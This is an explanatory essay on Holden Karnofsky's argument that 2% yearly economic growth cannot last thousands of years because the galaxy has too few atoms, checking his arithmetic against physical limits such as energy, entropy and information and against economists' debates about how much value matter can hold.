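# Karnofsky's "More on 'multiple world-size economies per atom'" and the limits of growth

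## What Karnofsky claimed and why he wrote a second post

Holden Karnofsky's *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* is a blog post about how long the world economy can keep growing at its present pace. He published it on his blog, Cold Takes, on 27 August 2021 to answer objections to an earlier post, *This Can't Go On*. In that post, he had argued that growth of 2% a year cannot last another 8,200 years, because every atom in the galaxy would then have to support more than one economy the size of today's. Some readers replied that life can keep getting better without using more matter, so a shortage of atoms need not stop growth.

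Karnofsky used a limit on growth thousands of years away to support a claim about the present. He argued that if growth at today's rate has to end, then the few centuries that have it are unusual, and people alive now should be ready for that rate to change.

### The author and the series

Karnofsky helped to found Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. According to Harvard's biographical page *Holden Karnofsky*, it has been among the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk and pandemic preparedness since 2015. In June 2021 he announced in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Alexander Berger would lead it with him. Berger took global health, scientific research and farm animal welfare, among other causes, and Karnofsky kept the grants meant to affect the very long-run future. He wrote in the announcement that evidence and track records in his half of the work are “often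 quite thin”, and that some of its key premises would probably stay unclear for decades. In his posts on Cold Takes, he tries to argue for premises of that kind in public.

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in April 2024. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported that he joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025; his wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president. The page for his Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *The most important century* (2025), gives his title as Member of Technical Staff. He works mainly on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling the risks of more capable models, and led the work on the version released in February 2026.

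*This Can't Go On* belongs to a series of eleven posts, collected in Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*. The series' thesis is that the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity. Karnofsky thought there was a good chance that this century's technologies would lead to a world where humans as we know them are no longer the main force in events. Whatever replaced them might then build very stable civilisations across the galaxy, lasting billions of years. He thought advanced AI was the most likely cause, and he put the chance of AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future" at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

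In the opening posts, Karnofsky argues that humanity's era is remarkable if its descendants ever spread through the galaxy, whether that happens in a hundred years or a hundred thousand. He also describes technologies that could bring the date forward, above all digital people, which are minds like human ones that run on computers and could be copied and sped up. *This Can't Go On* turns from the era to this century, before the series discusses in detail when advanced AI might arrive. The order matters because the thesis is so strange that Karnofsky, by his own account, was sceptical of it for many years. In a later post, he argues that claims about AI in this century should not face too high a burden of proof, partly because the century is already special in ways that anyone can see without studying AI. The argument about growth and atoms helps show that the century is special. Because it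 does not forecast AI, a reader could accept it while rejecting every date in the forecasts.

### Real growth, and why 2%

Output is the market value of everything an economy produces in a year. Suppose a village produces only bread. One year it bakes 100 loaves and sells them at $1 each, and the next year it bakes 102 and sells them at $1.05 each. Its output in dollars rises about 7%, from $100 to $107.10, but most of that rise comes from the higher price. Real growth excludes price changes, so the village's real growth is 2%.

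This growth compounds, because each year's 2% applies to a larger pile of bread than the year before. At 2% the doubling time is about 35 years, so the village bakes about 200 loaves after 35 years and 400 after 70. After 350 years, or ten doublings, it bakes roughly a thousand times as much as at the start, and after 700 years a thousand times a thousand, or a million, times as much. Such numbers are shorter to write as powers of ten. A thousand is 10^3, a 1 with three zeros after it, and a million is 10^6. Multiplying two powers of ten only requires adding the small raised numbers, which makes large powers easy to underrate. For example, 10^70 is seven 10^10s multiplied together, which is far more than seven times 10^10. In the figures Karnofsky used in 2021, the world's yearly output was a little under 10^14 dollars, or a hundred trillion. That amount is what he means by a “world-size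 economy”.

Karnofsky measures the future economy in multiples of today's, in real terms, so the number of dollars or cents per atom doesn't affect the result. If the village kept its books in cents, every figure would be a hundred times larger, but the village would have the same amount of bread.

Karnofsky explains in a footnote why he assumed 2% growth when the world economy was growing faster than that. World growth includes what he calls catch-up growth, the rapid rise of countries that were recently poor, such as China. These countries can grow by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere, but they have fewer such methods left to adopt as they catch up. For a projection over thousands of years, he wanted the growth rate of the most developed economies, and his guess for this “frontier growth” was 2%. The lower rate is also less favorable to his argument, because at 3% a year the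 economy would reach in about 5,500 years the size that it reaches in 8,200 years at 2%.

He checked the guess against US data and got 2.5% a year for 2000 to 2020, 2.2% for 2010 to 2020 and 2.05% for 2015 to 2020. These figures look too high. In the series he linked to, the official estimate of US real output, output grew from about $13.2 trillion in the third quarter of 2000 to about $18.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2020, both in 2012 dollars, or roughly 1.7% a year. Part of the shortfall is due to the pandemic, which had cut output in the final year. The difference barely affects his argument, since reaching the same multiple at 1.7% takes about 9,600 years, which is still short compared with the age of the human species.

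### Two charts and one sentence about atoms

*This Can't Go On* opens with two charts of the size of the world economy. One starts in about 1950 and has a logarithmic vertical scale, on which growth at a constant percentage rate makes a straight line. The line is nearly straight, and a dotted line extends it into the future at the same slope. Karnofsky calls this picture “Business As Usual”. It fits what most living people remember, which is a world that changes noticeably from decade to decade but slowly enough that a person can take a few years to adapt.

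The other chart, the "This Can't Go On" picture, starts in about 5000 BC. Its line is jagged and steepens until it is close to vertical at the right-hand edge, where several dotted lines fan out toward quite different futures. Both charts use the same historical data, from work by David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The years since 1950 make up about 1% of the longer chart. Growth of a few percent a year has lasted for a couple of hundred years, out of thousands of years of civilisation. Karnofsky adds that science shows a similar pattern. In Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*, a history of inventions that begins four million years ago, 553 of the 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Karnofsky grants that reference books may favour the recent past.

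The charts show that the present growth rate is new, if the estimates for early centuries are roughly right, but not that it must end, because growth that has only recently become fast might stay fast. Karnofsky describes the dotted projections as rough and "visually suggestive". He argues separately that the rate is temporary, using a claim about atoms adapted from a 2009 calculation by the economist Robin Hanson. If the world economy grows 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it will be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

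Even in the first post, Karnofsky wrote that one could imagine technology that would support multiple world-size economies per atom, though he said it would require a transformation far beyond anything in history so far and he would not bet on it. He thought it much more likely that people would run out of new scientific insights, innovations and resources, and would stop getting a few percent richer every year. He is blunter in the summary at the top of the post, where he says that growth cannot stay this fast for much longer because there are not enough atoms.

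### The readers who asked “why is that impossible?”

In the follow-up, Karnofsky reports that some readers found 8,200 years of such growth “so obviously impossible” that it needed no further discussion. Others asked why it should be impossible, since creativity could keep raising the quality of life without using more and more material.

Ordinary experience supports the second response. A good novel needs no more paper than a bad one. If the village in the example learns to bake better bread from the same flour, and people will pay twice as much for a loaf because of the taste, a careful statistician counts the improvement as real growth, though the number of atoms in the loaf has not changed. Comparing the size of an economy with a number of atoms is therefore inconclusive without some account of how much value an atom, or a large arrangement of atoms, can hold. The first post left this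 to the reader's intuition. Karnofsky tries to provide that account in the follow-up, which he tells readers who already agree with him to skip unless they would enjoy the detail.

Karnofsky first concedes that there could conceivably be several world-size economies per atom if people discovered an experience so good that the market priced a single instance of it at an astronomical multiple of today's world output. He then asks how good life would have to be after about 10,000 years of 2% growth if every atom in the galaxy were a person. He argues that an economy of such value would no longer consist of humans in human bodies having human kinds of fun. Somebody would have had to work out the basic principles of what people value and how to arrange matter to get the most of it. But a civilisation that knew those principles would probably use them at once and quickly approach the limit, so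 it would be odd for it to keep improving by exactly 2% a year for thousands of years more.

The objection was about whether such growth is possible, but Karnofsky's reply is about whether it is likely. He says the argument was “never meant to be a mathematical proof” and that growth of 2% for that long remains possible in theory, but he asks for a positive reason to expect it. The current trend is only a couple of hundred years old, and he sees no grounds for extending it over another 10,000. One could equally project the older pattern, in which growth speeds up, until it meets some limit on how much value fits into a given amount of matter. Or one could expect growth to decline gradually and never return to today's level.

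This argument is strong against someone who simply extends the trend since 1950, because a projection fifty times as long as the record behind it needs some support from outside that record. It is weaker against a reader who makes no forecast and only doubts that value per atom has a limit, because the lack of a good reason to expect 2% growth is not evidence for such a limit. Karnofsky bases his belief that “the limits are somewhere” on how extreme the numbers become.

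The follow-up also states an assumption that the first post had left out. By 2% growth Karnofsky means "2% really real growth", in which people get 2% more each year of whatever is valuable, taken as a whole, about a year of world output today. He thinks that those who expect wealth to rise without more material already mean something like this. In his view, anyone who believes that recent growth has been more "fake" than this, and will continue to be, is having a different debate. The stipulation makes the argument cleaner by ruling out growth that exists only in the accounts, but it leaves a small gap, because the 2% comes from statistics of measured output, while the argument applies it to value in a much wider sense, which nobody measures. Measured output could perhaps keep rising at 2% while value in this wider sense rose more slowly or stopped, and in that case measured output would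 never reach his limit.

### The argument in four steps

The two posts together contain the following argument.

1. Steady growth of 2% a year multiplies output, within about 8,200 years, by more than the number of atoms that anyone could reach in that time. This is arithmetic joined to an estimate from astronomy.
2. A given amount of matter can hold only so much value. The readers who asked “why is that impossible?” doubt this, and the follow-up offers reasons for it without proving it.
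3. So growth at this rate is temporary. The conclusion needs both of the statements above it, since an economy with no ceiling on value per atom could pass the atom count and carry on.
4. So the present is unusual, and it may come before a larger change: growth could stop, speed up greatly or end in a catastrophe. The count of atoms cannot show which of these is likely, and for that Karnofsky turns back to the long chart and to what new technology might do.

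## From 2% growth to the number of atoms in the galaxy

The growth factor of 3 × 10^70 in the first step of the argument comes from 8,200 years of 2% growth (1.02^8200), or about 234 doublings. For the number of atoms, Karnofsky takes the highest estimate of the Milky Way's mass that he found on Wikipedia, 4.5 × 10^12 times the mass of the Sun, or about 9 × 10^42 kg. Dividing this by the mass of a hydrogen atom, about 1.67 × 10^-27 kg, gives 5.4 × 10^69 atoms. Hydrogen is the lightest atom, so treating the whole galaxy as hydrogen gives the highest possible count, which favours his opponents. After 8,200 years there would be about six of today's world economies for every atom.

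A short formula covers this case and every variation on it. Let g be the growth rate, N the number of atoms and k the number of world economies that each atom supports. The economy reaches that size after T years, when (1 + g)^T = N × k, so

T = ln(N × k) / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, one world economy per atom and 2% growth, T is about 8,100 years.

The date depends on the logarithms of N and k, so even huge errors in them move it very little. At 2% growth, each factor of ten adds ln 10 / ln 1.02, or about 116 years. If there were a million times as many atoms as Karnofsky assumed, the date would be about 700 years later. The same delay would result if each atom could support a million world economies instead of one. Even about 6,500 years of growth would require each atom to yield a dollar of output per year.

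The growth rate matters much more. At 1% a year the date roughly doubles, to about 16,100 years.

### Counting the atoms again

Karnofsky's count is too high, because most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter, which as far as anyone knows does not form atoms. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, put the mass of the Milky Way and its surroundings at 3 × 10^42 kg, of which about 6.5% is ordinary matter. That leaves roughly 10^68 atoms and shortens the time to reach the limit by about 200 years, to 7,900 years.

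Astronomers disagree about the galaxy's total mass. Melchiorri and Ruchika (2026), in *The Rotation Curve of the Milky Way*, review a reading of recent star measurements that puts it at only 2 × 10^11 solar masses, less than a twentieth of Karnofsky's figure. But most of the disagreement is about dark matter, so it barely affects the estimated number of atoms. *Distinct Gas and Stellar Circular Rotation Curves in the Milky Way Galaxy* (2026) gives one estimate of 3.7 × 10^11 solar masses, 16% of it ordinary matter, for the region within about 86,000 light-years of the centre. That is about 7 × 10^67 atoms, close to the count from Sandberg and Manheim's figures even though the total mass is a quarter of theirs.

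Nobody could reach all of these atoms in time either. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, and a ship leaving Earth now at the speed of light would have travelled 8,200 light-years by Karnofsky's date. If the galaxy were a flat disc with its atoms spread evenly, a circle of that radius would contain less than 3% of them. Counting only those atoms shortens the time by almost another 200 years, to about 7,700. Karnofsky used the speed of light only to rule out travel beyond the galaxy, so he counted far more atoms than the future economy could reach.

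The Earth has about 10^50 atoms, and at 2% growth there would be one world-size economy for each of them in about 5,800 years. Counting the rest of the galaxy's atoms adds only about 2,100 years, for a total of 7,900. Today's world economy has the whole Earth at its disposal. If every future world-size economy needed as many atoms as the Earth has, the galaxy could hold about 10^18 of them, and growth at 2% would reach that number in about 2,100 years. To get from there to one world-size economy per atom, value per atom would have to rise by a factor of 10^50, which would take the other 5,800 years. The calculation therefore already allows for 10^50-fold growth without more matter, and a reader who objects that Karnofsky has ignored such growth must hold that this allowance is too small.

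### Hanson's version

Robin Hanson made the original calculation in his 2009 blog post *Limits to growth*. He assumed that the world economy doubles every fifteen years, which is growth of about 4.7% a year. Ten thousand years contain 667 such doublings, for a total growth factor of about 10^200. Hanson put the number of atoms at about 10^57 in the solar system and 10^70 in the galaxy, and noted that the galaxy holds most of the mass within a million light-years. With ten billion people at the start, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.

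Karnofsky used Hanson's number of atoms but a lower growth rate of 2% a year. At that rate the economy grows tenfold every 116 years, compared with every 50 years at Hanson's rate. The economy would reach one present-day world economy per atom after about 3,500 years at Hanson's rate, and Karnofsky's rate more than doubles that time. The lower rate is easier to defend because Hanson's includes the catch-up growth of poorer countries. Hanson also counted people per atom, while Karnofsky counts whole world economies, each equivalent to billions of people. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) applies Hanson's rate to the lower threshold of one person per atom and gets about 3,000 years.

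Hanson's total of 10^200 is more striking, but it depends on his choice of ten thousand years as the end date. Karnofsky's version benefits from starting with the date at which the economy passes the number of atoms, because that date does not depend on where the calculation ends.

### Energy, entropy and information

An economy can reuse the same atoms every year, but not the same energy. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, calculated on his blog Do the Math how long energy use could keep growing at 2.3% a year, a rate he chose because it multiplies use by ten every century. Starting from 12 terawatts (trillion watts), he found that humanity would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,350 years. The Milky Way has about 100 billion stars, or eleven factors of ten, so humanity would need the whole galaxy's output about 1,100 years after that. Karnofsky cites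 this post for his figure of 2,500 years. He adds that he does not know whether the average star is as bright as the Sun, but an error of a factor of ten would move the date by only a century.

Murphy repeated the exercise for the journal *Nature Physics* in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), starting from 18 terawatts, and got 1,300 years for the Sun. Fusion or some undiscovered fuel would not help, because after about 1,400 years any source at all would have to outshine the Sun. On Earth the trouble comes much sooner. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, which the planet can shed only by radiating it into space. Murphy adds this waste heat to the sunlight the Earth absorbs and solves for the surface temperature:

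T = [(F(1 − α) + p e^(rt)) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33

In this formula, T is the temperature in kelvin. F is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and α is the fraction of it that the Earth reflects, 29%. Waste heat starts at p, about 0.1 watts per square metre measured on the same basis as F, and grows at the rate r for t years. The constant σ relates temperature to radiation, and the 33 degrees account for the greenhouse effect. Waste heat is negligible at first, but after a little over 400 years the surface reaches the boiling point of water. Murphy uses this to illustrate how absurd the extrapolation is and expects energy growth to end well before then.

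A looser limit comes from entropy, a measure of disorder whose total never falls. The world uses about 5 × 10^20 joules a year. Released as heat at ordinary temperatures, that energy creates about 10^41 units of entropy, in multiples of Boltzmann's constant. A given mass has the most entropy as a black hole, about 10^77 units for the mass of the solar system and 10^101 for that of the galaxy. If yearly entropy production grows by 2% a year, the running total reaches the solar system's limit in about 4,000 years and the galaxy's in just under 7,000. Murphy's dates are earlier because he counts only the light that stars give off, while this limit includes everything a civilisation's matter could ever yield.

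Physics also limits how much information can be stored. The Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981, limits the information inside a sphere of radius R containing energy E to 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. Sandberg and Manheim give 2.5 × 10^106 bits for the Milky Way, but they omit the ln 2 that converts the result to bits. Including it gives about 4 × 10^106. A store of information that began as a single bit and grew 2% a year would reach that limit in about 12,400 years. Starting from 10^23 bits, about twelve billion terabytes, shortens the time to about 9,700 years.

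Elsewhere, the paper uses a far larger figure, 10^134 bits, which comes from multiplying a limit per cubic centimetre by the galaxy's volume. This is a mistake, because the underlying bound grows with a region's surface area, not its volume. Known ways of storing data fall well short of either figure. Storing one bit per atom, for example by using the two stable isotopes of carbon in a diamond, would give the galaxy about 10^67 bits by the paper's estimate.

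| Ceiling | What it limits | Growth assumed | Years until reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms of the Earth | Output, at one world economy per atom | 2% | 5,800 |
| Atoms of the galaxy | Output, at one world economy per atom | 2% | 7,900 to 8,100 |
| Output of the Sun | Energy used per year | 2.3% | 1,300 to 1,400 |
| Output of the galaxy's stars | Energy used per year | 2.3% | 2,400 to 2,500 |
| Entropy, solar system to galaxy | All energy ever turned into waste heat | 2% | 4,000 to 7,000 |
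| Bekenstein bound for the galaxy | Information stored | 2% | 12,400 from one bit |

The dates differ mainly because the quantities start at different distances from their ceilings. Energy use is about 10^13 times smaller than the Sun's output, while a single bit is more than 10^100 times smaller than the Bekenstein bound. Computing power has usually grown much faster than 2% a year, so at that pace it would reach its limits sooner. Center on Long-Term Risk quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that a one-kilogram computer could become about 10^40 times as powerful as those of his day, which would take 250 years if power doubled every two years. At 2% a year, the same improvement would take more than 4,600 years.

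Only the atom rows involve output, because Karnofsky stipulates one world economy per atom. The other rows limit physical quantities, which would limit value only if a unit of value always needed some fixed minimum amount of the resource. A commenter on Hanson's post at Overcoming Bias made this point about information, noting that the Bekenstein bound restricts how many distinguishable states a region can have but not how much any of them is worth.

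### What expansion at the speed of light adds

A civilisation could not escape these ceilings by spreading through space, because its resources would grow too slowly. After t years of expansion at the speed of light, it would fill a sphere with a radius of t light-years and a volume of (4π/3)(ct)^3. If matter were evenly spread, its resources would grow as the cube of time, at a yearly rate of 3/t. That rate would be 3% after 100 years, 2% after 150 and 0.3% after 1,000. By Karnofsky's date it would be below 0.04%. In a flat galaxy it would be lower still, since a sphere wider than the disc is thick reaches new stars only around its rim. After the galaxy and its small companions, the civilisation would have to cross a gap of about a million light-years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large neighbour.

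Sandberg and Manheim conclude that growth must in the long run become at most polynomial, meaning that it follows some fixed power of time and falls behind any constant percentage rate. To put numbers on this, they ask what average return humanity could earn over the next 100,000 years if it invested everything it has. At 2% the economy would become 10^860 times as large. They compare that with a series of increasingly generous assumptions:

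- Turning the whole mass of the galaxy into plutonium, at its 2007 price of $5.24 a milligram, gives 0.075% a year.
- Turning it into 4 × 10^40 people, each producing $1 million a year from the start, gives 0.08%.
- If each of those people produces as much as the whole world does today, the rate is 0.1%.
- If each produces 10^100 dollars a year, it is 0.3%, and cutting the period to 60,000 years, roughly the least time in which anyone could reach the far side of the galaxy, raises it to 0.51%.

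Their starting figure for present wealth is ten times too high, since $100 trillion a year discounted at 2% is worth $5 quadrillion, not $50 quadrillion. Correcting it changes the first rate by about 0.002 percentage points. The results barely move for the same reason that Karnofsky's date barely moves. Multiplying the total by 10^100 adds only 230 to its natural logarithm, which they then divide by 100,000 years. The rates are also averages. An economy that grew 2% a year for 8,100 years and then stopped for good would average about 0.16% over the whole period, so the low rates are consistent with thousands of years of fast growth at the beginning. The figure of 10^100 dollars a person is an arbitrary choice, not a physical limit, so someone who believes that value per person has no ceiling can replace it with a larger one.

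### Can essential resources become almost free?

Murphy uses an economic argument to connect the physical ceilings with output. If physical activity stopped growing when it made up half of the economy, while total output kept rising tenfold each century, its share would fall to 5% after one century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials would then cost almost nothing relative to incomes. Murphy finds this absurd because everybody needs these things and their supply is fixed, so one person could afford to buy them all and then raise the price. He concludes that the physical share must settle at some minimum and that growth would then stop, probably within a century of the end of physical growth. For instance, if the share could not fall below a quarter, the economy could only double.

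The claim that the share has a minimum is plausible when the resource is scarce, but growth need not stop when the share reaches it. Imagine that the village from the earlier example bakes the same 100 loaves every year, and the villagers always spend half their money on bread. Meanwhile, its musicians improve the quality of their music by 2% a year. Statisticians who weight each product by its share of spending would record real growth of 1% a year for as long as the music keeps improving. The minimum share for bread slows growth but doesn't end it, so Murphy's argument also requires that everything else eventually stop improving.

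Murphy nearly concedes this himself. In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, his reconstruction of a dinner conversation, an economist accepts that energy could not fall below about 1% of output, but objects that chefs could keep inventing better desserts from the same ingredients. Murphy admits in an epilogue that such steady improvement is a form of growth and could perhaps last for thousands of years, but he doubts that it could continue at 2% a year.

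Abbot and Malani, a geophysicist and a law professor at the University of Chicago, answer him more directly in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (*PLoS ONE*, 2025). They start from the identity that growth in power use equals population growth plus growth in income per person, minus growth in output per unit of power. From 1965 to 2020 those rates were 1.54%, 1.73% and 1.2% a year, so power use grew by 2.07% a year. If population stopped growing and the other trends held, power use would rise by only 0.53% a year. They estimate that dangerous waste heat would then be 1,500 to 2,000 years away, compared with about 300 years at Murphy's rate.

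Abbot and Malani's main model adds a theory of innovation. Output depends on labour, capital, power and general productivity, and productivity grows as workers find new ideas. A parameter β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. They then assume that output keeps growing at its historical rate and calculate the power this would require. With β at 1.045, which roughly fits the past, waste heat becomes a limit in about 300 years. It becomes a limit in under 200 years if β is 1.1, in more than a thousand if β is 1, and never if β is 0.9.

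Much of this sensitivity comes from how they set up the model. By their estimate, power accounts for only about 2% of output, so 1% more power raises output by 0.02%. If productivity growth falls short by a tenth of a percentage point, power use has to grow about five points faster to make up for it. In a real economy, output would grow more slowly instead. The dates therefore show how long a fixed rate of growth could continue, but are poor forecasts of when the Earth might overheat.

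Abbot and Malani take their results as support for an "optimistic future" in which growth continues for a thousand years or more. They take β from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found values from 0.9 to 7.2 in different sectors, with a median of 2.5. At the median, however, the model reaches the waste heat limit in less than a century. The optimistic results require a value near the bottom of the range, though a shrinking population or moving industry into space would also relieve the problem.

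They have a better reply to Murphy's point that motors and lamps cannot become much more efficient. They argue that output is not a physical quantity and that applying physical limits to it is a "category error". A new pill that prevents dementia, for example, adds a lot of value for almost no extra energy. They also show that economies have changed their mix of materials quickly. Since the 1960s, land use has fallen by 1.83% a year relative to power, while aluminium use has risen by 2.25%.

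But they accept that population has physical limits. If population grew 1% a year, human bodies would match the mass of the Earth in about 3,000 years, and their heat would reach the waste heat limit in 1,400. They also say they neither assume nor conclude that economic growth is unlimited. Their disagreement with Murphy is about the next few centuries, so it has little bearing on Karnofsky's much longer horizon. A thousand years of 2% growth would multiply output by about 4 × 10^8, whereas his calculation multiplies it by about 10^70.

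## How much value a piece of matter can hold

Two economists at George Mason University, Bryan Caplan and Robin Hanson, debated the second step of Karnofsky's argument twelve years before he made it. Hanson had written that growth at familiar rates could not last ten thousand years, because people would eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms. Caplan replied in a 2009 Econlib blog post that economics is about value, not matter. He expected working virtual reality within a century and saw no reason why growth of 1% or even 10% a year could not then continue forever inside simulations. He doubted that a shortage of computing power would prevent this, because he thought few people would care whether a simulated world was accurate down to the microscopic level.

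Hanson answered with his count of atoms. In a second post at Econlib (2009), Caplan imagined a universe with one person and one very good virtual-reality machine. Inside the machine, the person can make anything happen by thinking it. Caplan asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours, if he regards virtual reality as a good substitute for the real thing.

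One of Caplan's readers pointed out that granting infinitely many wishes need not be infinitely good. If the god satisfies his most important wishes first, each later wish adds less. If the first adds one unit of well-being, the second half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on, all of them together add only two units. But the total can also grow without limit while each wish adds less than the last, as in 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, so the number of wishes alone doesn't determine whether their total value is infinite.

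Sandberg and Manheim note that even if the god's life were infinitely better than ours, reaching it would be a single jump in value, not steady growth of something like 2% a year. They also argue that in a finite universe "infinitely better" can always be expressed with finite numbers. Suppose that any amount of good A is better than any amount of B, that any amount of B is better than any amount of C, and that no more than M units of each can exist. They give each unit of C a value of 1, each unit of B a value of M + 1 and each unit of A a value of M² + 1. The last value is too small, because with M = 1 it makes A and B equal. Replacing it with (M + 1)² repairs the proof, and the three goods then work like the hundreds, tens and units of an ordinary number.

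### Hanson's dice

In a reply to his own post, Hanson asked readers to imagine someone living at subsistence level who can either move for certain to today's average living standard, which he put at twenty times subsistence, or roll 69 ten-sided dice. If every die shows a 1, the person's living standard becomes 10^140 times subsistence, and otherwise nothing changes. Hanson calculated that someone with a common kind of risk aversion would choose the dice. He meant this to show how fantastic such a living standard would have to be.

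The result depends on how well-being rises with income. Let c be income as a multiple of subsistence, u(c) the well-being it brings and p the chance of winning. The dice are the better choice when

p × [u(10^140) − u(1)] > u(20) − u(1)

Hanson assumed that well-being rises with the square root of income. The prize is then worth 10^70 units and the certain offer adds about 3.5, so the person should accept a chance of winning as small as 1 in 3 × 10^69. Other relationships between income and well-being give very different answers.

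| Well-being at income c | Longest odds worth accepting |
|---|---|
| c (no risk aversion) | 1 in 5 × 10^138 |
| Square root of c | 1 in 3 × 10^69 |
| Fourth root of c | 1 in 9 × 10^34 |
| ln c | 1 in 108 |
| 1 − 1/c | 95 in 100 |

Hanson also mentioned the fourth root and said that such a person would prefer to roll 35 dice, but by this formula they should accept at most 34.

On the logarithmic curve, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, and subsistence counts as zero. A life at 10^140 times subsistence is then only about 108 times as good as a life at today's average. Odds of 1 in 108 are long, but they give no reason to think the prize is absurd. The last curve has a ceiling, so no income is large enough to justify more than a 5% risk of missing the certain offer. Economists often use curves like these last two, and a reader who finds either plausible can accept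 Hanson's arithmetic without sharing his disbelief. The living standard might still be physically impossible, but the gamble is not evidence of that.

### Karnofsky's experience and his perfect year

Karnofsky prices his astronomically valuable experience at 10^85 of today's dollars, which is 10^71 times the world's current annual output. If one person had it once, the economy would exceed one world economy per atom, but all the value would be held in the roughly 10^28 atoms of that person's body.

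Karnofsky uses a gamble to convey how good this experience would have to be. Someone who was indifferent to risk and valued their own life at about one year of world output should accept almost certain death in return for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If everyone who has ever lived took the gamble, they would almost certainly all die. Karnofsky correctly estimates that even with one gambler for every atom in the galaxy, there would be around a 90% chance that nobody won (e^−0.1 is 0.905). If the person valued their life at $10 million instead, they should accept even longer odds of 1 in 10^78.

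Karnofsky then builds up to numbers of the same size from the value of a single second. He supposes that the best second of somebody's life was worth as much as the whole world's output that year. It could hardly have been worth more, he reasons, since the year's output included that second. A "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds. He values it at 3 × 10^8 world economies, but a year has only about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so his figure is ten times too high. If each of 10^70 atoms were a person having a perfect year, the total would be 3 × 10^77 world economies instead of his 3 × 10^78. At 2% growth, the economy would reach that total in about 9,010 years, 116 years sooner than with his figure. The error favoured his opponents, so correcting it leaves his argument intact.

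After another 1,200 years of 2% growth, the economy would be about 20 billion times larger again. Every atom would then have to be a person whose year was 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

The perfect year is a more generous allowance than it may appear. Eight billion people live through about 2.5 × 10^17 seconds between them each year. If one second is worth as much as all of those together, it is 2.5 × 10^17 times as good as the average second. Without this allowance, if every atom were a person living an average year of today, 2% growth would reach the total in about 7,000 years. Karnofsky therefore allows his opponents 2,000 years of growth from improvements in the quality of experience before further growth would require something better than perfection.

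### Is twice the income twice as good?

A critic applied the gamble to smaller differences in income, where hardly anyone would take it. Americans produce more than twice as much per head as Greeks, so by Karnofsky's reasoning a Greek should play Russian roulette with half the chambers loaded for the chance to live at the American average. The Roman Empire was perhaps 50 times poorer per head than modern America, so by the same logic an American threatened with exile to ancient Rome should accept a 98% chance of death to avoid it.

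The critic blames two assumptions. The first is that happiness rises in proportion to income, but an American's life is plainly not 50 times as good as a Roman's. The second is that people accept a risk of death in proportion to the happiness they stand to gain. Even someone who thought modern life five times as good as Roman life would probably refuse a five in six chance of dying to get it, because death is bad in itself, beyond the loss of a pleasant future.

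The objection about death makes little difference at Karnofsky's scale. If dying were a million times worse than he supposes, the acceptable odds would shorten from 1 in 10^71 to 1 in 10^65. Hanson's version avoids the problem because the loser stays poor rather than dying. The objection about income matters much more. As the table of curves shows, it can shorten the odds from 1 in 10^138 to 1 in 108.

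Karnofsky anticipates part of this objection in a footnote, where he calls the assumption of risk-neutrality "iffy" and grants that a person might value the experience at much less than 10^71 times their own life. The same person, he says, might still pay a sum that could save an extraordinary number of other people's lives. That is true, but prices already work this way. A billionaire who spends $100 million on a painting could have saved thousands of lives instead, and few would conclude that owning the painting does more good than saving those lives would. The price mostly reflects how little the billionaire will miss the money. If people may pay astronomical sums for something that is not astronomically good, as Karnofsky allows, an economy of 10^85 dollars need not contain anything that humans can't imagine.

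He could reply that he is talking about value, with money only as an illustration. That would make the gamble easier to defend. Sandberg and Manheim explain that we can't tell how many times better one outcome is than another from a ranking of outcomes, but we can from choices between gambles. If someone prefers a 1% chance of A to the certainty of B, and measures both from the outcome of losing, A must be worth more than 100 times as much as B. If one experience has 10^71 times the value of another on this scale, a 1 in 10^71 chance of it is by definition worth as much as the certainty of the other. Greece and Rome show only that income is a different scale.

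But this reply weakens the link with economic growth. Suppose well-being follows the logarithm of income and the population stays constant. After 8,200 years of 2% growth, everyone's income would be 3 × 10^70 times today's, and by the measure used to evaluate gambles, their lives would be about 55 times as good as today's average. A life that good is hard to picture, but it is not obviously more than matter could support.

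### More arrangements than atoms

Other readers objected that Karnofsky had counted atoms, when value comes from how people arrange them. The number of possible arrangements rises exponentially with the amount of matter. A store of N bits has 2^N possible states, so the galaxy's limit of about 4 × 10^106 bits would allow a number of states with about 10^106 digits, compared with 71 digits for Karnofsky's growth factor. If value could double with every added bit, growth of 2% a year could continue for about 10^108 years.

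However, counting states is a poor way to measure value. The number of possible fifty-letter text messages exceeds Karnofsky's growth factor, but nobody would infer that the best message is 10^70 times as valuable as an average one. Doubling a computer's memory squares the number of states it can be in, but lets its owner run only about twice as many programs. Sandberg and Manheim calculate the largest number the galaxy could store, but they also doubt that anyone values only the storage of huge numbers.

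A more modest version of the objection is that nobody could try every arrangement, so a civilisation might keep finding better ones indefinitely, and Hanson was too quick to assume that people will learn everything worth knowing about arranging atoms. But the improvements could keep getting smaller. The fact that musicians will never run out of possible three-minute recordings is no reason to expect each year's best song to be 2% better than the last.

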